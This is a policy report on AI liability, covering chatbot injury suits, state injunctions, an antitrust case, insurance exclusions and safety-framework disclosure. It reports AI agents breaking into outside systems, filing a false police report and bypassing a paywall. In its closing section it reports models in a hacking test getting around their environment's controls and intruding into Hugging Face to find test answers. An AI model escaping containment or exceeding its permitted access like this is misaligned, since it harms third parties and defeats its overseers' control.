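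More families sued in November 2025. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI before one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases share questions about whether GPT-4o was defective, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Coordination lets the families share the cost of obtaining OpenAI's files. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so the suits may have had little to do with the removal.

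Lawsuits continued after the parental controls launched. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, killed himself on 22 April 2026, nearly seven months after the launch. His parents say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that it did not alert them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has tested these claims yet. An alert can reach only a parent who has linked accounts with their child, and a parent who sees no sign of trouble has little reason to link them.

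### Shootings, Florida and eight more states

Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against third parties. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for gun violence in June 2025. The company closed it, but she opened another, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting. Seven families sued in April, and 30 more people who were at the school sued in September. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported their allegation that officials responsible for public relations overruled the safety team's recommendation to tell the police. OpenAI denies this and wants the first seven cases heard in British Columbia.

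OpenAI has since agreed to new policies on how it works with Canadian police, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Canadian regulators demanded a change in February, after a newspaper revealed that the company had flagged the account. The families sued two months later, so the regulators and the press deserve more credit than the lawsuits for starting the process.

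On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance (National Law Review, 2026, *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*). The case followed a criminal investigation into a 2025 shooting at Florida State University whose accused gunman had used ChatGPT. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Victims' families have brought their own suits over the shooting, and on 25 November OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss them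 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

In August, two months after Florida sued it, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter guardrails and parental controls. The same month, Meta settled states' claims over children's safety on social media, for $18 billion according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI could learn from that settlement without losing a case of its own. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia still sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly under consumer protection laws.

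### Grok and the limits of a user's contract

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued his AI company xAI in New York on 15 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). She says that its chatbot Grok altered photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that the company failed to remove the images from Musk's social network, X. The day before she sued, X had announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. St. Clair's suit can't have caused the earlier change, although xAI may have expected lawsuits.

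Much of the litigation since then has been over where the case should be heard. X's terms of service send disputes to courts in Texas, and a New York judge ordered the case moved there. In July that judge refused to delay the transfer while St. Clair petitioned an appeals court (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). xAI has also sued her for breaching its terms by filing in New York, and on 20 October a Texas judge let that claim continue (Clough, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, 2026).

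Women suing over similar images in a proposed class action have done better so far. On 28 September a California judge declined to pause their case or move it to Texas, according to *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026). The plaintiffs dispute that they accepted the terms. KQED reports that one created his account in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later revisions. A developer's terms do not normally bind people who have no relationship with it, but people pictured in images on a social network may also have accounts there.

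### How much credit the suits deserve

| Change | Date | Nearest suit | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: helpline pop-up, one-hour notice | 22 October 2024 | Garcia, same day | Press interest in the death |
| Character.AI: separate model for minors | December 2024 | Texas families, days earlier | Coverage of Garcia |
| OpenAI: break reminders | 4 August 2025 | Raine, three weeks *later* | Concern about flattering chatbots |
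| OpenAI: parental controls | 29 September 2025 | Raine, a month earlier | SB 243 pending; Senate hearing |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | Garcia ruling, six months earlier | SB 243 signed; federal bill and inquiry |
| xAI: limits on editing photographs | 14 January 2026 | St. Clair, a day *later* | Foreign bans; investigations |
| OpenAI: age estimates to apply teenage settings | January 2026 | Seven suits in November 2025 | SB 243 in force |
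| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Florida, two months earlier | Meta settlement |

Meta offers an imperfect comparison for separating the effect of lawsuits from other causes, because it faced less legal pressure over its chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Two weeks later, although it faced no lawsuit over a chatbot death, Meta said it would train the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. Press coverage and senators' anger were apparently enough to prompt the change. But Meta already faced large lawsuits over children's use of social media, so it was also under some legal pressure.

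Lawsuits probably had the most influence on the timing and detail of the changes. They also created much of the pressure on legislators, because Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to the Senate in September 2025 and the evidence they described came from their children's chat logs. Treating lawsuits and legislation as rival causes may therefore understate the effect of the suits, which gave reporters and lawmakers documents that the companies would not have published.

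Adding a parental control or losing some teenage users also costs a company less than delaying a frontier model, and none of the injury suits is known to have caused such a delay. By contrast, the medical device makers in Galasso and Luo's study introduced fewer products while in court. OpenAI has kept releasing new models while being sued, and the eight states accuse it of rushing from one to the next without enough testing.

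Companies take some legal risk when they fix a product during a lawsuit, because plaintiffs may be able to use the fix as evidence that the earlier version was defective. Most American courts don't allow this, but California's supreme court held in 1974 that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, and the coordinated ChatGPT cases are in California. OpenAI added safeguards anyway, perhaps because another death would have hurt the company more than the evidence would.

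### Asking a court to stop development

On 28 September 2026, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. Its attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, using features that prolong conversations, and developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The last demand would create pre-release accountability by court order instead of legislation.

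OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it was pausing the training of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, and it ended on 1 October. The motion therefore did not cause the pause. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

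On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to bar the companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their current best models, and to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own. Nagle notes in *Just the Docs* that the plaintiffs rely on a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

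A plaintiff who sues before being injured must show that the harm is coming, that it will affect the plaintiff and that money paid later would not be an adequate remedy. Federal courts require a threatened injury to be "certainly impending" or close to it. The nonprofits avoided that test by suing in state court, but California law lets private plaintiffs use this statute only if they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to AI's dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That argument might succeed, because California's supreme court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

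The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with AI agents breaking into a third party's platform, targeting a university library and an Australian health database, sending a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassing a paywall around Georgia's vote data. The agents all belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, yet the requested order would also bind Google, Meta and SpaceX. The plaintiffs also quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", but that is a guess about the technology's whole future, and the judge must consider the next few models from five companies.

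The judge would also weigh the certain, immediate harm of stopping five companies against an uncertain benefit, which would be smaller if other developers carried on. California normally requires a private plaintiff who wins a temporary order to post a bond covering the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. Four nonprofits could not cover the losses of five of the world's richest companies, so a judge would have to set a nominal bond or refuse the order. State attorneys general face fewer obstacles because consumer protection laws generally let them seek orders without having suffered a loss themselves. But an order about teenagers' use of ChatGPT would still fit the harms already alleged much better than an order about models that haven't been built yet.

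### Pressure to say less about danger

Both sets of plaintiffs use the companies' own warnings about AI against them. Florida's attorney general argues that OpenAI's leaders have practically endorsed his request, because Altman has called for the industry to slow down. The nonprofits quote Altman, Amodei, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on the dangers of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. They expect companies' top lawyers to push executives to tone down their warnings.

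National Law Review's article on the Florida suit recommends that companies keep thorough records of safety reviews and close the gap between what they know and what they tell users. A company can close that gap by telling users more, but it can also do so by writing down less, which is the incentive not to investigate that legal scholars fear.

Warnings can help a defendant. In 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over ChatGPT's false statement that he was accused of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. That warning was specific enough for users to act on, but a teenager's parents can't act on a prediction that AI might end the world. In court, such a prediction mostly helps to prove that the speaker knew of a danger.

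Executives have not obviously stopped talking about risk. On 30 November, six months after Florida sued, Amodei was still asking Congress for mandatory waiting periods. Securities law also requires Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, to disclose material risks to investors, and its 10 November filing warned about the scale of harm a catastrophic incident could cause. Any chilling effect would be easier to hide in internal emails and test reports, which outsiders will see only if a case reaches discovery.

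### The antitrust suit

AI company leaders also face a legal risk if they act together on their warnings. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

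The subscribers will need to cite more than speeches. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that rivals can act alike without having agreed to, and that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual agreement. The subscribers must also show that a slowdown harmed them, for example by giving them a weaker chatbot for the same price. OpenAI released new models after the September speeches, which weakens their case.

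If the companies did agree to delay their models, good intentions might not be a legal defense. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that engineers could not ban competitive bidding among themselves on the ground that competition would make buildings unsafe. Rivals may jointly lobby for a law that slows all of them, because American courts protect petitions to the government from antitrust claims. A company may also wait on its own, as Anthropic does before using a new model in research. The suit is therefore most likely to discourage private agreements among rivals, such as one to adopt a common testing period. Such agreements would reduce the pressure to race that Gan and Tan describe. If Florida won an order against OpenAI, the order would not be an agreement with rivals, but it would bind only OpenAI.

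### Harms that lead to suits and harms that do not

Most of the injury suits involve one known user, a saved conversation and a death or attack that nobody disputes. These facts make it easy to identify the developer, though not to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four such private suits from one day in October, including one by James Gates, who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped charges against her for lack of evidence, so he may struggle to prove what she did, let alone what the chatbot contributed.

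In the largest settlement over AI, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for copying pirated books. Copyright law lets owners of registered works collect damages within a fixed range without proving a loss, whereas a bereaved family must prove in each case that the AI caused the death. Claims for purely financial losses are rarer. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI to recover the cost of dealing with baseless legal filings that someone wrote with AI help, and it will have to overcome courts' usual reluctance to compensate such losses under negligence law.

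The organisations whose systems rogue agents entered are not among the plaintiffs in these cases. Their losses may have been too small to justify a suit, and some may depend on the developers as customers or partners. Companies that criminals hacked with AI's help are not among the plaintiffs either, probably because few can find out which model was used. One wrong answer about ibuprofen or a tax return usually does not justify a lawyer's fee. State attorneys general can combine such small harms into one case, and the October complaints mention bad tax advice and dangerous medical advice.

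They also mention the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, one of the few claims so far about what a developer does with a model before releasing it.

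## Insurance and company finances

Businesses usually buy insurance against lawsuits, and many people who want AI developers to face liability expect insurers to help make developers careful. Insurers have a financial reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. They can charge less to developers that test their models, refuse to cover those that don't, audit developers, and deny claims when a developer breaks the policy's conditions, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in a reply to sceptics. Fire insurance is the usual example of this working. Underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most American states and towns have written model codes from private bodies like it into law, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report.

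Insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer now bears the loss. Insurers limit this problem, called moral hazard, by checking what the company does and pricing accordingly. A small policy limits how much incentive pricing can provide. In the earlier example, the developer's $20 million of testing cuts the chance of a $2 billion cyberattack from 5% to 2%. If its policy pays at most $300 million, testing saves the insurer 3% of that on average, or $9 million. No insurer would give a $20 million discount to save $9 million, so the rest of the incentive has to come from losses the developer would pay itself.

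Insurance also depends on liability law. When a California working group suggested in 2025 that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs, the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) objected that this probably would not work without liability. A company that nobody can sue has little to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly concludes that insurers can influence only the harms that the law makes someone pay for. If hacking victims cannot find out which model the attackers used, an insurer has no reason to charge the developer for that risk.

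### What insurers excluded and what they sold

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, and most people assumed they covered it. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. Jones Day expects many insurers to adopt the new wording because the industry relies heavily on these forms (*AEye on Coverage*, 2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, drafting an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could be enough to void the cover.

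More than 60 property and casualty insurers asked state regulators in 2026 to let them exclude AI from coverage, and regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April, according to CSIS. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, received approval and then said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

One of insurers' main worries is that a flaw in one popular model could hurt the customers of thousands of policyholders at once, when insurance usually relies on spreading risk across unrelated losses. The other is that insurers cannot see how a business uses AI or whether the controls it describes exist. Past losses are little help because they range from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement.

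The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If the man on warfarin had got his bad advice from a pharmacy's chatbot and sued the pharmacy, its insurer might now refuse to pay. If the chatbot ran on OpenAI's model under its standard business terms, the pharmacy could recover from OpenAI no more than it had paid in the previous twelve months. The pharmacy might then drop the chatbot, but OpenAI would lose only a customer.

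CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity without insurance is effectively prohibited. Sales figures from 2026 do not show this effect yet. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers each bringing in at least $100,000 a year at the end of September, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. But policies renew at different times of year, so many of these customers may not have lost their cover yet.

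A few specialists sell AI insurance, and some test the system before insuring it. Munich Re agrees on an accuracy target with the customer and pays if the system falls below it. It insured an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating the tool. Beazley's underwriters ask standard questions about how a company governs its AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. These sums suit a mortgage lender, whose tool an insurer can check against thousands of past applications, but nobody has comparable records for a model that escapes its developer's control.

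### Cover for the frontier developers

OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Both sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims against the company. Aon, a large insurance broker, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that build models.

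OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money instead, and both it and Anthropic reportedly looked at creating a "captive", an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can have tax advantages, and it may buy some outside cover for its largest losses. Otherwise the developer still bears its own losses, so a captive adds little to what victims could collect. The person who judges the developer's safety work also works for the developer.

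In the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026, before listing its shares, Anthropic warned investors that insurers, perhaps even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the company might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also said that people could sue it over harm its models cause.

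Such warnings are weak evidence of what executives expect to happen. Companies list every danger they can think of, since a shareholder can sue over a risk they left out and hardly ever over one they included. The figures in company accounts are more informative but cover less. They exclude disasters that have not happened, and American accounting rules require a company to record a legal loss only once it is probable and the company can estimate it. Anthropic therefore recorded the $1.2 billion it still owed on the book settlement in June 2026, but it gave no total for its unresolved copyright cases, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*.

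### How much harm a developer could pay for

Anthropic's finances are now public enough to give a rough answer. On 30 September 2026 it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. In November it raised another $119.5 billion, before costs, from its share listing and a private sale, according to finanzen.at's *Here's How Much Cash Anthropic Has After Its IPO* (2026). The last column of the table values each death at $10 million, a little less than the figure American agencies use when they weigh safety rules. Courts have no fixed value for a death and often award less.

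| Source of money | Amount | Deaths it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| A policy like the one OpenAI reportedly bought | $0.3 billion | 30 |
| Anthropic's book settlement, for comparison | $1.5 billion | 150 |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, 30 September 2026 | $132 billion | 13,200 |
| The same, plus the money raised in November | $251 billion | 25,100 |
| Anthropic's expected market value before listing | Over $1 trillion | About 100,000 |

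Anthropic could pay damages in the lawsuits now in court, and even for the smallest event that SB 53 calls a catastrophe (just over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage). It might also be able to pay for a large cyberattack or a small epidemic. It would become judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages, somewhere in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The last two rows show different limits, one on compensation and one on deterrence. Victims can quickly collect only what the company has in cash or can borrow, and much of that money is needed for other things. Anthropic has about $901 billion of contractual commitments, mostly for computing, and roughly $71 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. In a bankruptcy, suppliers with broken contracts would have claims alongside the victims'. Liability can deter beyond the amount victims could collect, because shareholders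 could lose the whole value of their stake. But once the expected bill passes about $1 trillion, a worse disaster costs shareholders nothing more. At the table's rate, the bill for a pandemic that killed a million people would be about ten times that amount.

Most other developers would reach the limit much sooner. A start-up with $500 million that publishes a capable open-weight model could not pay damages for 51 deaths at this rate.

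### The case for compulsory insurance

Several writers propose requiring AI developers to buy insurance. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, has called on governments to impose a requirement modeled on the one for nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) also uses the nuclear precedent to argue for mandatory insurance. Like Weil's proposal, these requirements would restrain overconfident developers, because a developer that disputed the insurer's estimate of the risk would still have to pay the premium.

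Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, think insurers would do much less than this. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they draw on cyber insurance, where insurers have had more than two decades to improve their customers' security. According to CSIS's account of their research, insurers instead competed on price and generous cover, asked shallow questions, enforced their conditions unevenly, and paid customers' ransoms, which may have financed more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents because they do not expect insurers to gather the data themselves.

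Cyber insurance has one notable success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, the second code or device needed to log in, an industry standard. This precaution suited insurers because it was cheap, plainly useful and either present or absent, so one question on a form could cover it. Asking whether a developer has tested its model's ability to deceive its overseers would tell an insurer much less, because the developer could truthfully answer yes after an afternoon's work.

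The reply on the Institute for Law & AI's site points out that moral hazard must be compared with the already distorted incentives of AI companies. A developer that would go bankrupt in a disaster already ignores much of the danger, so even moderately good monitoring by an insurer could make it more careful. The argument is persuasive for harms larger than the developer could pay for. For smaller harms, a company with $250 billion already bears the full cost, and generous insurance could only make it less careful.

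Users also eventually pay for developers' insurance. The law professor Mark Geistfeld, in an abstract posted by LexBlog, argues that strict liability would make people pay twice, since many victims already have health insurance. A chatbot user with health insurance would pay for his own policy and, through the price of the chatbot, for part of the developer's. This argument is weaker for victims who aren't the developer's customers and for businesses whose own policies now exclude AI.

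### Nuclear power's pooled liability

The American nuclear industry shows how compulsory cover can work when private insurers will not carry the whole risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065, payment for an accident comes in layers:

1. The operator buys private insurance of about $500 million for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, the operators of every reactor in the country pay up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
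3. Above that total the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

A nuclear plant's operator pays even if a supplier was at fault, so victims don't have to work out which company to blame. In a serious accident, the operator also gives up most of its usual legal defences. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the first layer of coverage. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ten times the whole American pool.

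Developers that share the cost of disasters have less reason to test their own systems and more reason to insist that the others test theirs. Suppose five AI developers agreed to split the cost of any disaster equally, and one was considering the $20 million of testing in the earlier example. Its share of a $2 billion loss would be $400 million, so testing would save it only $12 million on average, and it would not test. But the testing would save the other four a total of $48 million, so they would insist on it if they could see whether it had been done.

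After Three Mile Island, reactor operators set up a joint institute that inspects members' plants and compares their performance, so each operator can see how well the others run theirs. Utilities in different regions lose little by allowing these inspections. AI developers, by contrast, sell to the same customers, and an inspector would learn the secrets their rivals most want. The antitrust suit described earlier would also make their lawyers nervous about a shared testing standard, so an independent inspector would probably have to examine the developers instead.

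Five developers could match the nuclear pool for about $3.2 billion each, which Anthropic could easily afford, but covering a trillion-dollar disaster would take $200 billion each, most of the money Anthropic held after its listing. CSIS adds that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, under one regulator, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. The law would need a clear test for which of those losses counted as one event.

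American nuclear power depends on regulation as well as insurance, so it is not evidence that insurance can replace regulation. Every reactor needs a federal licence before it can run, and federal inspectors work at the plants. The cap on liability was a concession to attract investors. It weakens the operators' reason to prevent the worst accidents, and licensing has to make up for that.

Choosing how much insurance to require of frontier developers is harder than the nuclear example suggests. If Congress required $300 million of cover, that would equal about 0.1% of Anthropic's liquid funds, and the main benefit would be whatever inspection came with the policy. If it required $50 billion, insurers might refuse to sell at any price, and the developer could not lawfully release its model. Private insurers would then in effect decide whether to license a release. A requirement in the tens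 or hundreds of millions of dollars makes most sense for smaller companies that adapt models or run agents, much as Texas required bonds of oil producers.

### What premiums and exclusions reveal

A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives no information about either. It shows that insurers cannot price the risk, not that the risk is high. In June 2026, the insurance broker Gallagher Re reached a similar conclusion about frontier models with restricted access, writing that insurers, who cannot examine these models, were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

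Premiums would be better evidence if they varied with conduct. If two developers bought the same coverage and one paid half as much after longer testing, outsiders would learn that an insurer with money at stake trusted the tests. No such comparison is public for frontier developers. Even an accurate premium would reflect only harms that lead to claims during the policy period, typically twelve months. It would exclude damage above the policy limit and harm that victims cannot trace.

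Premiums can also be too low because insurers haven't assessed the risk. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that neither mention agents nor charge for them. The company sells AI insurance and gains if insurers worry about this exposure, but its estimate is consistent with a move by Verisk that month. Verisk confirmed on 10 July, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

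## What AI companies did under testing, disclosure and audit rules

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for six months and the EU's rules on general-purpose models for almost a year. That is a short time, but long enough to see whether companies did new safety work or mostly wrote down what they already did.

### What developers published in California

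Companies covered by SB 53 can largely comply by continuing what they were already doing. Several had published safety frameworks before the law passed, following a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul. The leading developers were also releasing "system cards", which report test results, with their main models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

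The clearest change is that some companies now have a legal compliance document alongside their voluntary policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The website TensorFeed reports that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. It argues that a company can rewrite its voluntary policy whenever it likes but can't quietly back away from the legal one. Readers may still struggle to notice if a company does. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that Anthropic's compliance framework was on its fourth version by July 2026 and that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so readers can see the company's list of changes but can't check it against the old text.

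Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, also compared the commitments in successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Zhu found that someone who read only a company's own announcement or list of changes would not learn of 64% of the material changes. In about half of those cases, the company named the type of commitment that had changed but not how it changed, and in the rest it gave no hint of the change.

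Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The same revisions also added 173 new commitments, compared with 230 that companies weakened, removed or moved. A third of the additions came from one revision by Meta.

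Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", although the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. SB 53 penalises companies that break their own frameworks, so they have some reason to write vaguer thresholds, which are harder to break. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

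SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially modifying its framework. Zhu found that companies failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had an effect. A company can explain why it changed its framework without listing what it changed, and Zhu proposes requiring that list. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, which weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments. SB 53 does not define a material modification, so it is unclear whether xAI broke the law.

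The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude for the first round of coding and for the later checks, and no second person coded the documents independently. Most disagreements in the checks were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part.

The best-known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. The dispute was largely about what the framework's wording meant, and the group argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing state law, and no fine under SB 53 has become public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already pointed out that nobody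 knows what legally counts as a violation.

Companies also disclosed little under a separate California law on training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a short OpenAI document that mentions synthetic data without detail, and a single brief Google statement that covers products from Search to YouTube. xAI went to court, arguing that such disclosures would give rivals a "roadmap" to its methods.

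Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. Companies have started designing these practices, but the state won't have its scheme for designating auditors until 2028.

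### The European code and the AI Office's first questions

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Meta still wrote a longer safety framework in 2026, and that revision added more new commitments than any other in Zhu's study.

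The European Commission used its new enforcement powers within a month of getting them. In late August 2026 its AI Office sent more than 30 companies formal requests for information, which can lead to an investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about twenty other companies questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, which dates the requests to 29 August. The Commission can fine a company that gives a misleading answer.

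Virkkunen confirmed in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's requests. The requests do not imply that anyone broke the law, and the Commission was still reviewing the replies in mid-October.

Along with the safety questions, the Commission sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model. Virkkunen explained that advanced models had become harder to assess, so evaluators needed great expertise and enough time. The Act could produce new safety work here, because a company can't give evaluators more time by rewording a document. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it may lack the staff to use them well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain,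 which judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, as critics of European regulation expect, but the best-known cases involved laws other than the AI Act. Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, months after its American launch, once it had dealt with questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, while it was arguing with regulators over training on Europeans' posts. Apple held back its AI features that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and released them on European iPhones in 2025. All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose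 models began, so they show that legal risk can delay a European launch but not how much delay the AI Act adds.

### Which duties applied to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got around its controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

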